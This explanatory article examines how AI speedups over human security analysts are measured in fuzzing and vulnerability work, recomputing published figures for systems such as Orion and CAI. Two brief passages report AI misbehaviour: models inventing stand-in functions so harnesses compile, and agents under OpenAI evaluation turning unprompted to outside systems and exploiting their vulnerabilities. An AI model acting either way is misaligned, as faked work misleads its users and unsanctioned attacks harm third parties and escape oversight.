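# Measuring How Much Time AI Saves in Security Work Compared with Human Analysts

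## What is being timed when AI and human analysts are compared?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a server or run code on somebody else's machine. Security analysts look for these mistakes, work out which ones matter, and write or request fixes. Much of this work is slow reading of unfamiliar code. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have given parts of it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually with tools such as a compiler, a debugger and source code search. A language model that plans its own steps and uses such tools is called an agent. Many of the resulting papers and announcements report that the AI did in minutes what takes an analyst days, a speedup of tens, hundreds or thousands of times.

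A speedup is the time a task takes a human divided by the time it takes with AI, so its size depends on the task timed and the hours counted. Fuzzing is the practice of running a program on a large number of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. It is a useful example because its stages are distinct and recent AI systems cover all of them.

### One campaign on a small library

The example here is cJSON, a C library that other programs use to read and write JSON, a common text format for data. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports running an agent system of that name on cJSON and 19 other libraries, counts about 13,000 lines of code and 78 public functions in cJSON. The order of work below follows the account of human practice in *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025), which also describes a system the two built at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

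The analyst starts with interface identification, which means choosing the functions or entry points worth testing for vulnerabilities. The choice depends on how likely a function is to contain bugs and whether an attacker can get data into it. In cJSON, the parser is the obvious candidate because it handles text from outside. A language model with tools can also draw up a list. Orion measures length, branching and call counts with ordinary code-analysis software, uses a model to spot risky memory operations and parsing code, and has the model combine the results into a ranking. Orion doesn't use a threat model, the analyst's account of who might attack and how, so its ranking reflects where a fuzzer is likely to find bugs but not who can reach them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, had a model score the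 150 functions that an indexing tool found in cJSON, including internal ones, and the model selected 36.

The next step is to write the fuzz harness, a small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. For the cJSON parser, a dozen lines are enough to turn the fuzzer's bytes into a string, call the parser and free the memory. Other functions need objects that the harness must build in the right order and release afterwards. The analyst reads documentation and existing callers, writes a draft, compiles it and fixes it. An agent follows the same cycle, using the compiler's error messages as feedback. Yang and colleagues' system, HarnessAgent, produced working harnesses for 35 of the 36 selected functions.

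A harness can compile and run without fully working. Lyu and colleagues describe one for the compression library zlib that reaches the compression function but can never exercise the code for optional file headers, however long the fuzzing runs, because it supplies no header. Models also sometimes invent a stand-in for a function they cannot find so that the harness compiles, a shortcut that a professional would not take. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, 10 of the 56 harnesses that passed the usual checks contained such stand-ins.

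A fuzzer reaches more code when it starts from example inputs. For cJSON, a person would collect a few dozen JSON files, some ordinary and some odd, and perhaps a list of the symbols the format uses. Orion has the model write scripts that generate such files, while FuzzAgent fetches them from related projects. Across all 20 libraries, FuzzAgent's files raised the number of code branches reached by 19.9% compared with starting without examples, against 16.9% for the files people had prepared for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. On cJSON the gain was tiny, from 858 branches to 869, because the format is so simple that example inputs help little.

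Then the fuzzing run begins, and for hours or days nobody has to do anything, though some analysts prefer to stay involved. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 research works in which people monitor a run or steer it past an obstacle. Agents can also steer a run. FuzzAgent, for example, stops a harness whose coverage has levelled off and writes another to reach the code it missed. But a language model does not make the fuzzer's processor any faster, so a 24-hour run takes 24 hours whether a person or an AI set it up.

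If the program crashes, someone has to triage the crashes, working out which are real, which share a cause and how serious they are. One bug can cause several different-looking crashes, and the harness itself may be at fault. In the video library libaom, a generated harness reserved memory for one image layout while the fuzzer's input could select another. The crash occurred deep inside the library and looked like a library bug. Human analysts and FuzzAgent's crash agent both investigate such crashes by replaying them in a debugger and inspecting the values in memory. Across the 20 libraries, the crash agent reduced 1,098 raw crash reports to 128 candidate bugs, of which 102 turned out to be real, including three in cJSON.

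The last steps are the patch and its review. The analyst or a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) changes the code to remove the cause of the crash, rebuilds the library, replays the crashing input and runs the tests. Orion's patching agent also runs this loop and returns only patches that compile and stop the crash. A developer then accepts, edits or rejects the patch. Reviewers may know things that no tool can look up. Lyu and colleagues removed the false alarms they could detect themselves, then dropped six more candidates because of maintainers' replies. In three of those six, the program was behaving as its maintainers intended, but the intended behavior had not been documented.

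In a 24-hour run on cJSON, FuzzAgent spent roughly 8.9 hours of agent activity on writing harnesses, 9.1 on operating the fuzzer, 2.9 on studying coverage and 2.5 on crashes. Building the library and preparing inputs took under 40 minutes together. Anyone who times "fuzzing with AI" therefore has to decide which of these stages to include.

### Automated and assisted work

An AI system can enter this workflow in two ways. In assisted work, a person carries out the task with AI help, as when an analyst writes the harness and asks a model why it fails to compile. In automated work, the AI system carries out the task itself, and people at most prepare it and check the result. The two kinds of work need different time measurements. An assisted analyst is busy for most of the task, so timing the analyst captures nearly all the human effort. When an agent works alone, its log records only the agent's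 time, so someone must separately record any time people spend on preparation and checking.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence up to November 2026, offers a scale for the degrees between the two. The idea comes from the levels of driving automation, which depend on how much of the driving is left to the driver. The scale's six levels apply separately to four tasks: discovering a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch.

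| Level | What the AI system does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Advises | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps on instruction | Planning and connecting the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or stepping in when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
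| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works across many of them for long periods and recovers from its failures | Nothing within the task |

Work at A1 is clearly assisted, and work at A2 mostly is. Work at A3 and above is automated, though an A3 agent that needs a person to step in every half hour is a borderline case. A system qualifies for a level only if most of its results are correct.

AI systems have moved up these levels quickly. Google (2023) had a model write harnesses within OSS-Fuzz, and Google (2024) described expanding that effort to simulate a developer's workflow. Lbath and colleagues place most 2024 systems at A2 and give harness writing as one example. By October 2025, agents had reached A4 on all four tasks. The first A5 results came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to outside systems without human direction and found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities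 in them.

A person who checks the results afterwards does not lower the level on the scale, because Lbath and colleagues use that check to measure correctness. This is reasonable for a scale of capability, since an agent that writes a sound patch unaided has shown that it can, however long a maintainer then spends reading it. But "autonomous" and "without human intervention" therefore describe the run, not how much human time the result requires. FuzzAgent completed all 100 of its runs (20 libraries, five times each) without intervention, which would put it at A4, but people still judged its 128 candidate bugs by hand. Lyu and colleagues themselves treat a manual check before reporting a bug as part of the workflow.

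### Speedup and time saving

The speedup is the human time divided by the time with AI for the same result:

speedup = human time ÷ time with AI

The time saving is the share of the human time that is no longer needed:

time saving = 1 − 1 ÷ speedup

If a task takes a person 10 hours, or 2.5 hours with AI, the speedup is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4× and the time saving is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The speedup can also be calculated from the saving by dividing 1 by the share of time that remains. An 80% saving leaves 0.2 of the time, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5×.

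| Speedup | Time left of a 10-hour task | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 20 hours | −100% |
| 1× | 10 hours | 0% |
| 2× | 5 hours | 50% |
| 4× | 2 hours 30 minutes | 75% |
| 10× | 1 hour | 90% |
| 100× | 6 minutes | 99% |
| 1,000× | 36 seconds | 99.9% |

When the speedup is already high, increasing it further saves little additional time. For a 10-hour task, going from 1× to 2× saves five hours, going from 10× to 100× saves 54 minutes, and going from 100× to 1,000× saves less than six minutes. Bazalii and Fleischer report speedups of 46 to 204 times for the stages of Orion's workflow, which correspond to time savings of 97.8% and 99.5%, a difference of less than two percentage points. Large speedups are also sensitive to small timing errors because the time taken with AI is so short. If the 10-hour task takes 6 minutes with AI but somebody forgot to count 6 minutes of human preparation,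 the true speedup is 50×, not 100×, whereas the same error would barely change a 2× speedup.

Values below 1× mean that the AI made the task slower, so the saving is negative. The phrase "50% faster" is ambiguous. It can mean that the task takes 50% less time, which is a 2× speedup, or that the work is done at 1.5 times the rate, which saves 33% of the time.

### Elapsed time, working time, machine time and money

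Effort can be measured in money or in at least three kinds of time. Elapsed time is the time from start to finish, including waiting. Working time is the hours of human attention spent on the task. Machine time is the hours that computers spend on the task, added up over all the computers. Yang and colleagues used 35 hours of machine time when they fuzzed 35 cJSON harnesses for an hour each. If all 35 ran at once on separate processors, the fuzzing would take one hour of elapsed time, and it need not take any working time.

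Suppose a team needs one harness for a moderately awkward function. All figures here are invented except the model fee. An analyst who earns $100 an hour starts at 9:00 on Monday, spends six hours on the harness between other duties, and finishes at 17:00 on Tuesday. Compiling and trial runs take 12 minutes of machine time. Alternatively, an agent writes the harness. A senior colleague who earns $150 an hour spends 15 minutes preparing the job, starting at 17:00 on Monday. The agent runs for 30 minutes, and the harness waits overnight until the colleague spends 45 minutes checking it, finishing at 9:00 on Tuesday. The model fee is 22 cents, about what Yang and colleagues paid per successful harness.

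| Measure | By hand | With AI | Speedup, or cost ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 32 hours | 16 hours | 2× | 50% |
| Working time | 6 hours | 1 hour | 6× | 83% |
| Machine time | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.4× | −150% |
| Money | $600 | $150.22 | 4× | 75% |

All four ratios are correct and describe the same harness. The elapsed-time ratio is the least stable. If the colleague had started the job at 9:00 and checked the result at once, the job would have taken 90 minutes, and the ratio would have risen from 2× to 21× with no change in anyone's effort. The money ratio is lower than the working-time ratio because a more expensive person did the remaining hour of work. This seems likely to be common, since judging a harness takes at least as much skill as writing one.

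Dividing the analyst's six hours of working time by the agent's 30 minutes of machine time gives a fifth ratio, 12×, which is larger than any in the table. Nobody in the example saved eleven-twelfths of their time, because the ratio mixes two kinds of time and omits the senior colleague's hour. It is very easy to produce because the agent's running time is in a log file, while human minutes have to be written down by hand.

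Published measurements diverge in the same way even when both sides are machines. On a common set of 243 functions, HarnessAgent ran for 9 hours 17 minutes and cost $35.73 in model fees, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's harness generator, ran for 4 hours 18 minutes and cost $6.46. HarnessAgent took 2.2 times as long and cost 5.5 times as much, but within three attempts it produced valid harnesses for 88% of the C functions, compared with 55% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Whether HarnessAgent is less efficient depends on how much a missing harness costs the team. If someone would have to write it by hand, a few cents of model fees hardly matter.

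### The question behind a fair comparison

A fair comparison of AI and human analysts establishes how much time the AI saves, what kind of time it is, who saves it, on which tasks, and at what quality of work.

Whose time is saved is the detail that speedup claims most often omit. A person who finds bugs with an agent may save days, but the maintainers who receive the reports get more work. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 the AI company Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers, and that 165 of those reports had led to a fix. Reports can go unfixed for many reasons, including low severity, but somebody still has to read them, and the finder's speedup does not include that time.

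Older, rougher estimates leave more of these details out. In 2023, Google estimated that doing by hand what its model-written fuzzing harnesses had achieved for tinyxml2, a small XML library, would take "at least a day's worth of work". This presumably means working time, but the estimate doesn't specify whose, and a tinyxml2 developer and a newcomer to fuzzing would need very different amounts. There is at least a rough description of the quality of work to be matched, since the harnesses covered most of the library's code.

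FuzzAgent's central claim about human effort is that it needs no human set-up, while rival AI tools need 5 to 12 hours per library. This claim holds up better, but it is narrower than it first looks. The hours are working time, which four PhD students logged as they went, and they cover only set-up. The students were new to the libraries, so a cJSON maintainer who already knows the build would probably save less. The hours also apply only to libraries new to the rival tools. When the students reproduced the set-up for libraries from those tools' own published tests, it took only about one hour each. On the 15 libraries that every tool completed, FuzzAgent reached 56% more branches than PromeFuzz, one of the two tools that needed 12 hours, so the saving did not come from doing a poorer job.

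Set-up time falls from 12 hours to zero, a saving of 100%, but the speedup is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The 12 hours are the time needed to prepare a different AI tool. Lyu and colleagues did not time a person fuzzing the same libraries by hand, so their figure can be used to compare tools but not to calculate a speedup over human analysts.

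## What does a reported speedup of 46 to 204 times rest on?

NVIDIA's Orion is a useful case to take apart because Bazalii and Fleischer published the times behind their speedups, so a reader can recompute them. Both work on the offensive security team for DriveOS, NVIDIA's software platform for vehicles. They ran Orion on OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, and in September 2025 they reported these times for three stages of the work:

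| Stage | Human time | Orion's time | Printed speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface identification | about 1 week | 62 minutes | 92× |
| Harness generation | about 2 weeks | 49 minutes | 204× |
| Patching | 1 hour | 1 minute 20 seconds | 46× |

### How Orion does the work

At each stage, Orion uses a language model for reading and writing, and compilers and other conventional programs for counting and testing. An indexer first makes the code searchable, so that the model can look up a definition or find every caller of a function.

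Orion's ranking combines seven measures of each function. For judgments made by the model, Orion sends it the same question several times in parallel and compares the answers, a technique called self-consistency. This makes the answers more reliable but takes longer, which accounts for part of the 62 minutes.

Analysts usually write a harness first and collect example inputs afterwards. Orion reverses the order because a model writes a better harness when it has a description of the input format and some examples. An agent then lists the state each function needs, such as an open file, and the state each function changes. It compares the two lists to find which functions must run before others, and it also looks for functions that clean up afterwards. A second agent uses these findings to write the harness, reviews its own code, compiles it and repeats the cycle until the harness passes.

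### Recomputing the ratios

A week can mean 40 hours of work or 168 hours on the clock. With a 40-hour week, interface identification takes a person 2,400 minutes, and 2,400 ÷ 62 is about 39×. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following:

| Stage | With 40-hour weeks | With 168-hour weeks | Printed speedup | Human time the printed speedup implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface identification | 39× | 163× | 92× | 95 hours |
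| Harness generation | 98× | 411× | 204× | 167 hours |
| Patching | 45× | 45× | 46× | 61 minutes |

The last column is the printed speedup multiplied by Orion's time. For interface identification, 92 × 62 minutes is 5,704 minutes, or about 95 hours.

Rounding can explain the patching figure, since a run of 78 seconds, rounded to 1 minute 20 seconds, would give 46×. The other two speedups match neither kind of week. No other length of week fits both, because the first needs about 95 hours and the second about 83. Rounding of the minutes and ratios can't explain the difference, because it moves the implied human times by only about 2 hours either way.

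Bazalii and Fleischer do not explain how they converted "about 1 week" and "about 2 weeks" into 95 and 167 hours, and the method cannot be worked out from the figures. In 40-hour working weeks, 95 hours is 2.4 weeks and 167 hours is 4.2 weeks. In clock time, they are about four days and almost exactly one week. The word "about" may mean that the recorded times were not close to one and two weeks, but neither pair would normally be rounded to those values.

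Counting a week as 168 hours instead of 40 multiplies a speedup by 4.2, even though the work is the same. The 40-hour week is right for measuring working time if the analyst did nothing else that week. If the analyst spent half the week on other duties, the task took 20 hours, and the speedup for interface identification falls to 19×.

The 168-hour week measures elapsed time, including nights and weekends, so Orion's time must include waiting too. Suppose someone starts the ranking at 17:00 on Friday. It is ready at 18:02, but nobody looks at it until 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours after the start. The speedup in elapsed time is then 168 ÷ 64, or 2.6×.

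The human times are also too rough to support a figure as precise as 204×. If "about 2 weeks" means 1.5 to 2.5 working weeks, the speedup is between 73× and 122×. With the same half-week margin, the "about 1 week" for interface identification gives a speedup between 19× and 58×.

For planning a team's work, the number of hours in the human baseline matters more than the speedup ratio, because speedups this high all save nearly the same share of time. If the human time was really 95 hours instead of 40, Orion replaced 55 more hours of an analyst's work.

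### The human weeks

The human times come from NVIDIA's internal data on tasks "comparable to the clib zero-days", meaning the two previously unknown vulnerabilities that Orion found in clib. Socket, a software security company, lists clib as a package manager for C, which developers use to fetch small C libraries. The wording suggests that NVIDIA's analysts did not do these tasks on clib itself, and that the weeks come from records of similar work elsewhere. The quality of this baseline depends on how similar that work was, but Bazalii and Fleischer do not describe the tasks or say what made them comparable.

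They also don't say how many analysts the data cover, how experienced those analysts were, or which tools the analysts used. Someone who has written a hundred harnesses may need a small fraction of the time a newcomer needs. A team that already had templates, code search and scripts for ranking functions would set a tougher baseline than one starting from an empty file.

The spread of the human times is also missing. Suppose NVIDIA had records of three harness tasks that took 16, 24 and 200 hours. The average is 80 hours, or two working weeks, which gives the 98× calculated above. The median is 24 hours, which gives 29×. Both would be legitimate summaries, but a reader who knew only the average would not learn that most of the tasks took three working days or less.

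The most serious omission is the number of harnesses. The ratio is meaningful only if the analysts produced as many in two weeks as Orion did in 49 minutes. If the analysts wrote ten and Orion wrote one, the human time per harness would be 8 hours and the speedup would be 9.8×. If Orion wrote ten and the analysts wrote one, the speedup would be 980×. The uncertainty about the length of a week affects the ratio much less.

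Outside estimates suggest that two weeks is a long time for a single harness. Google estimated that its tinyxml2 result, five harnesses that raised line coverage from 38% to 69%, would take a day or more to produce by hand. At five harnesses per eight-hour day, an analyst would spend 1 hour 36 minutes on each and write 50 in two working weeks. The comparison is rough, because Google's estimate has no upper limit and tinyxml2 is a small library.

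*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes a similar system called fuzzlab and also puts the human work in hours. It mentions "many hours of preparation" before each fuzzing run, including the time spent reading before writing a harness. So NVIDIA's two weeks probably cover either several harnesses or unusually difficult code. If they cover several harnesses, the speedup depends on how many, and that number is missing.

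Bazalii and Fleischer had presented Orion a month earlier, in August 2025, at the hacker conference DEF CON. The summary of their talk contains the phrase "significant improvements across all targeted areas" but no times, so it does not fill any of these gaps.

### The machine minutes

The abstract of the Orion paper describes the result as a 46- to 204-fold reduction in human effort. But the 62 minutes, 49 minutes and 80 seconds are machine time, and the table does not include the time people spend on preparation and checking. The reported speedup would be the same whether that work took 10 minutes or two days.

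Preparation can take considerable work because every project has its own way of building its code, and a harness has to fit into it. Bazalii and Fleischer acknowledge that Orion handles this incompletely. They see two possible remedies, requiring detailed input from the user or developing a separate component that analyzes build systems. Providing the input would take working time on every new project, while the component would take time to develop before the first run.

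A quick start-up may depend on a lot of earlier work. In CERT Polska's fuzzlab, the operator types a single command with the project's name and location, but that command relies on nearly 3,000 test programs, about 35 million stored test files and, for some projects, plug-ins that describe how to call the project's functions correctly. It would be unfair to count all the work of building these against one campaign, but it would also be wrong to ignore it, especially for a team that runs only a few campaigns.

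It is also unclear when the timing of Orion started and stopped. Orion generates example inputs and then uses them to write harnesses, but the table has no row for example inputs. The speedup is too high if the 49 minutes exclude that step while the analysts' two weeks include collecting inputs, and too low if the 49 minutes include it and the two weeks don't. Crash triage has no row either, although it has to happen before patching.

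It is hard to define when harness writing ends, because some faults appear only after fuzzing has begun. Orion's harness agent finishes once its harness passes self-review and compiles. At CERT Polska, fuzzlab monitors each harness as it runs, and the model rewrites any harness that crashes immediately, reaches no new code or stalls within the first 30% of its planned running time. A human analyst would also go back and fix such a harness. A careful record of the analyst's two weeks might include those repairs, but a measurement that ended at the first successful compilation would omit them.

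The table also excludes fuzzing time. Bazalii and Fleischer ran harnesses for 12 top-ranked functions in clib and a second library, each until it crashed or reached 24 hours. With one harness per function, that is up to 288 hours of machine time, or one day of elapsed time if all 12 run at once. Excluding fuzzing is reasonable when comparing working time, but in a comparison of elapsed time, adding the same day to both sides would greatly reduce the speedup for the whole campaign.

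Bazalii and Fleischer mention human checking only once in connection with the times, when they note that people still have to verify the patches and that this limits the possible speedup. They don't report how long this takes. This is a large gap for patching because the baseline is only an hour. If a developer spends 15 minutes reading the patch, the speedup can't exceed 4×, however fast Orion runs.

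### The quality scores

Bazalii and Fleischer tested the quality of Orion's output separately from its speed. They used clib, Uber's H3 mapping library, and a proprietary NVIDIA driver that controls a chip's input and output pins. People prepared reference answers. A program compared Orion's numerical answers directly with the references, and three Llama models judged whether its text and harnesses matched them.

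Orion's 95.5% score on interface identification measures how accurately it described functions, not how often it chose the right ones. The descriptions covered details such as a function's length, the number of functions that call it and the risky operations it contains. Four of the measures are counts that ordinary software produces, and Orion got all of them right. On the two judgments that the model had to make for all three projects, it scored 94.3% for functions commonly linked to vulnerabilities and 76.6% for dangerous expressions such as pointer arithmetic, an average of 85%.

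None of this shows that the bugs are at the top of Orion's ranking, or that an analyst given a week would have picked a worse list. A more direct test is the main measure CERT Polska uses for its own ranking, which is how many of the 10, 50 or 100 functions rated riskiest contain a bug. Scoring Orion's list and an analyst's list this way would let readers compare what the 62 minutes and the week produced.

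For harnesses, Orion's overall score was 88.9%, an average over eight criteria:

| Criterion | clib | H3 | NVIDIA driver | All harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes self-review and compiles | 100% | 100% | 42% | 88% |
| Uses all relevant input channels | 93% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Gives the input the right structure | 83% | 91% | 61% | 83% |
| Sets up what the function depends on | 48% | 87% | 27% | 68% |
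| Cleans up after each run | 90% | 100% | 33% | 84% |
| Avoids unnecessary calls | 97% | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| Uses the fuzzer's data properly | 83% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Calls the function under test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 87% | 96% | 69% | 89% |

The 89% average measures the share of criteria met, not the share of harnesses that were usable. A harness that meets seven of the eight criteria scores 87.5%, but it may be worthless if it fails to set up the function's dependencies. Bazalii and Fleischer count a missing dependency as a failure because it prevents the harness from running successfully. Every harness called the right function, a minimal requirement that raised the average.

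We can use the unrounded percentages to work out limits for the share of harnesses that met every criterion. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 29 harnesses for clib, 99 for H3 and 33 for the driver, or 161 in total. Eight criteria for each harness make 1,288 checks, and Orion's harnesses passed 1,145 of them, which gives the 88.9%.

Between 68 and 109 of the 161 harnesses, or 42% to 68%, met all eight criteria. The upper limit is 109 because only that many set up their dependencies correctly, the criterion that the fewest harnesses met. The lower limit assumes that the failures were spread across as many harnesses as possible. H3's harnesses failed 31 checks, and even if each failure was in a different harness, the other 68 had none. Clib had 29 harnesses and 31 failed checks, and the driver had 33 harnesses and 81 failed checks, so every harness in those two projects may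 have had at least one fault.

Some faulty harnesses are still usable. An unnecessary call only slows the fuzzer down, and a person may be able to add a missing set-up step in a few minutes. But that person first has to notice that the step is missing, and the automatic checks often miss it. In clib, all 29 harnesses compiled and passed Orion's self-review, so they would be counted as finished in a log file, yet 15 lacked set-up that the function needed.

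The result for clib is especially important because the time comparison refers to tasks like those in clib. If the harnesses produced in 49 minutes were of similar quality, about half would have needed repair before they worked, while the analysts presumably had working harnesses at the end of their two weeks.

On the proprietary driver, only 14 of 33 harnesses passed self-review and compiled. Orion often assumed the wrong header files, which declare the types and functions a harness needs, and misread the compiler's error messages. The build system was unfamiliar, as build systems often are in a company's own code. A speedup measured on work like clib is weak evidence of how much time Orion would save on such code.

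Bazalii and Fleischer report no quality score for patching. Orion returns a patch if the patched program compiles and no longer crashes on the input that crashed it before. Lbath and colleagues treat such tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a correct patch must remove the cause of the vulnerability without breaking the software. They also found that patching and patch checking are the least measured parts of AI vulnerability work, so Orion is not unusual.

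### A large gain all the same

Orion found two new vulnerabilities in clib. One was a stack buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and an attacker could control what it wrote. The other was a null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing and normally crashes. Both came from harnesses and example inputs that Orion had generated, so at least some of the harnesses worked and the ranking led to code with real bugs. The finds are evidence that Orion can find vulnerabilities, but they don't measure its speedup because no analyst did a matching search.

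Orion saves a lot of drafting time under either convention for the week. The more cautious 40-hour week gives speedups of 39× for interface identification and 98× for harness generation, not counting time spent checking the output. Even if NVIDIA's records overstated the human time fourfold, the tasks would have taken 10 and 20 hours by hand, and the speedups would be 9.7× and 24×. An analyst who starts Orion in the morning can have a ranked list and a set of draft harnesses by lunch. That is a very good start on a project like H3, where at least two-thirds of the harnesses met every criterion, but on a project like the driver, most of the output needs fixing.

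The quality scores also come from a 2025 model, and models have improved a lot since then. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. Orion running on a current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes in the table above. The speedup estimate would still need a better human baseline, because the number of harnesses NVIDIA's analysts wrote in their two weeks would still be unknown.

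## Where should the human time come from?

NVIDIA took Orion's human times from its own records of similar work. Other teams ask an expert for an estimate, look up how fast people solved the task in a competition, time hired experts, or set professionals and an AI system to work on the same target. These methods measure different things, and they err in different directions:

| Source of the human time | What it measures | How it distorts the speedup |
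|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | How long someone expects the task to take | Either way, and by an unknown amount |
| Company records | Time booked on earlier, similar tasks | Too high if the records include waiting or extra work |
| First solve time | Time until the fastest team had the answer | Too low if many teams raced, far too high if nobody started promptly |
| Timed experts | Time that hired people took on the task | Too high if they were new to the code, too low if failed attempts are left out |
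| Professionals on the same target | What people achieve under the same conditions as the AI | Less biased, but dependent on a few individuals |
| Historical project | Total effort of a famous piece of work | Too high if the old project covered more |

### Estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, assigns a human completion time to every task in its main set of hacking exercises. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The six longest tasks, at eight to twelve hours each, have only a few human timings.

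AISI uses these times to measure how difficult tasks are, rather than dividing them by the AI's times. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rough estimates are good enough for tracking how fast models improve. If every human time were double the true value, every model's result would double too, and the rate of improvement would stay the same. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that does similar measurements for software tasks, adds that random errors hardly affect the trend when task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

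A speedup has no such protection against errors in the human time. If an expert guesses eight hours for a task that really takes four, and an agent finishes in 30 minutes, the speedup is reported as 16× instead of 8×. The risk is greatest for long tasks, which are expensive to time and so are the most likely to have only an estimate. They also matter most for current models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

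Errors in the reference an estimator uses also carry over into the estimates. Peters (2025), a software engineer, used AI help to estimate most of the human times for a set of hacking tasks, with competition records as the main reference. The best models had a 50% chance of solving tasks estimated to take humans about six minutes, a tenth of the length METR had found for software work. A reader objected that competition records show the fastest group's time, and Peters agreed that this could explain a significant part of the gap. For a follow-up, Peters planned to pay a security professional for estimates and compare them with the competition records.

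Researchers can improve expert estimates with little extra work by having the experts also estimate some tasks that other people have already been timed on. If their estimates average 1.5 times the measured times, researchers can divide the remaining estimates by 1.5, which turns an eight-hour estimate into 5 hours 20 minutes. Without this check, a speedup based on estimated human times is also an estimate, even if the AI's time was logged exactly.

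### First solve times

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. The organizers log when each team submits it, so human times already exist for many difficult tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four competitions and lists the first solve time for each, which is the time the fastest team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

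First solve times rank tasks well by difficulty. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded in most attempts at tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and without hints they solved no tasks with longer times. But a first solve time is the fastest solver's time, and a typical analyst takes longer.

Suppose five teams take 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 hours to solve a task, and an agent takes 30 minutes. The agent's speedup is 4× against the fastest team, 10× against the median of 5 hours, and 12× against the average of 6 hours. Using the first solve time as the human baseline therefore gives only a third of the speedup that the average gives.

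The gap grows with the number of entrants, because a large field is more likely to include an exceptionally quick team. If each team has a 1% chance of finishing within an hour, the chance that at least one of ten teams does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 500 teams, it is over 99%. First solve times for the same task could therefore differ greatly between two competitions with equally skilled entrants if one had many more teams.

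A first solve time is also a team's elapsed time. If four people worked together for two hours, they did eight hours of work, and counting that as two hours of one analyst's work lowers the speedup further.

Recorded solve times can also overstate how long a task takes, because the clock usually starts when the organizers release the task, and a team may solve several others first. In a crowded competition, somebody probably starts at once, but with fewer competitors, days can pass before anyone does.

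### The 3,600× claim

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source system of hacking agents from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The paper reports that CAI was up to 3,600 times faster than humans in specific tasks and 11 times faster overall on 54 exercises. The human time for each exercise is the best performer's. For exercises from Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking challenges and competitions, it is the first solve time.

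The closest match to 3,600× in their results is an exercise called Extraterrestrial Persistence, which Hack The Box rates as very easy. CAI solved it in 56 seconds, and the first solve time is 2 days 7 hours, a ratio of 3,558. It seems unlikely that anyone worked on a very easy exercise for 55 hours. Another very easy exercise, Alien Cradle, has a first solve time exactly 60 seconds longer. The most likely explanation is that both became available together and somebody first tried them two days later, solving one a minute after the other. If so, nobody was working on the exercises for nearly all of the "human time".

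Other entries are just as odd. The first solve time for SpookyPass, also very easy, is nearly five days. CAI took 19 seconds, a ratio of 21,975, so 3,600× isn't the maximum. The first solve time for An Unusual Sighting is 10 seconds, barely enough to read the question, which suggests that the solver already knew the answer.

The overall figure of 11× is the total human time divided by CAI's total time, so a few very long human times can dominate it. Extraterrestrial Persistence, Alien Cradle and SpookyPass account for 64% of all the human time. The robotics category accounts for another 24%, and its human time is exactly three and a half days, which looks more like a round estimate than a measurement. Leaving these out changes the result considerably:

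| Exercises included | Human time | CAI's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 355 hours | 31 hours | 11× |
| Without the three very easy exercises | 128 hours | 31 hours | 4.1× |
| Also without robotics | 44 hours | 31 hours | 1.4× |

The remaining human times still come from the best performers, so CAI's advantage over a typical analyst would be greater than 1.4×. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also chose the best-performing combination of model and agent design for each exercise, which biases the comparison in CAI's favor.

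Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested CAI on 11 of Hack The Box's "machines", complete computers that a player has to take over. CAI needed 27 hours in total and the fastest humans needed 16, a speedup of 0.6×. On 18 shorter Hack The Box challenges, the speedup was 346×. Machines require longer chains of steps, which CAI handled less well, and the researchers also note that people compete much harder on machines. They consider machines the more realistic benchmark.

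The reported 156× cost advantage has the same weakness as the speedup. It assumes a rate of about $48.50 for all 355 human hours, or $17,218 in total, but nobody would pay an analyst for two days when they weren't working on an exercise.

Later papers from the same group repeat the largest ratio with fewer qualifications and apply it to the whole system, although it comes from one very easy exercise. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) says in one passage that tools like CAI discover vulnerabilities 3,600 times faster than humans, omitting "up to". *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its abstract, although it gives the 11× average later.

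### Contests between AI and human teams

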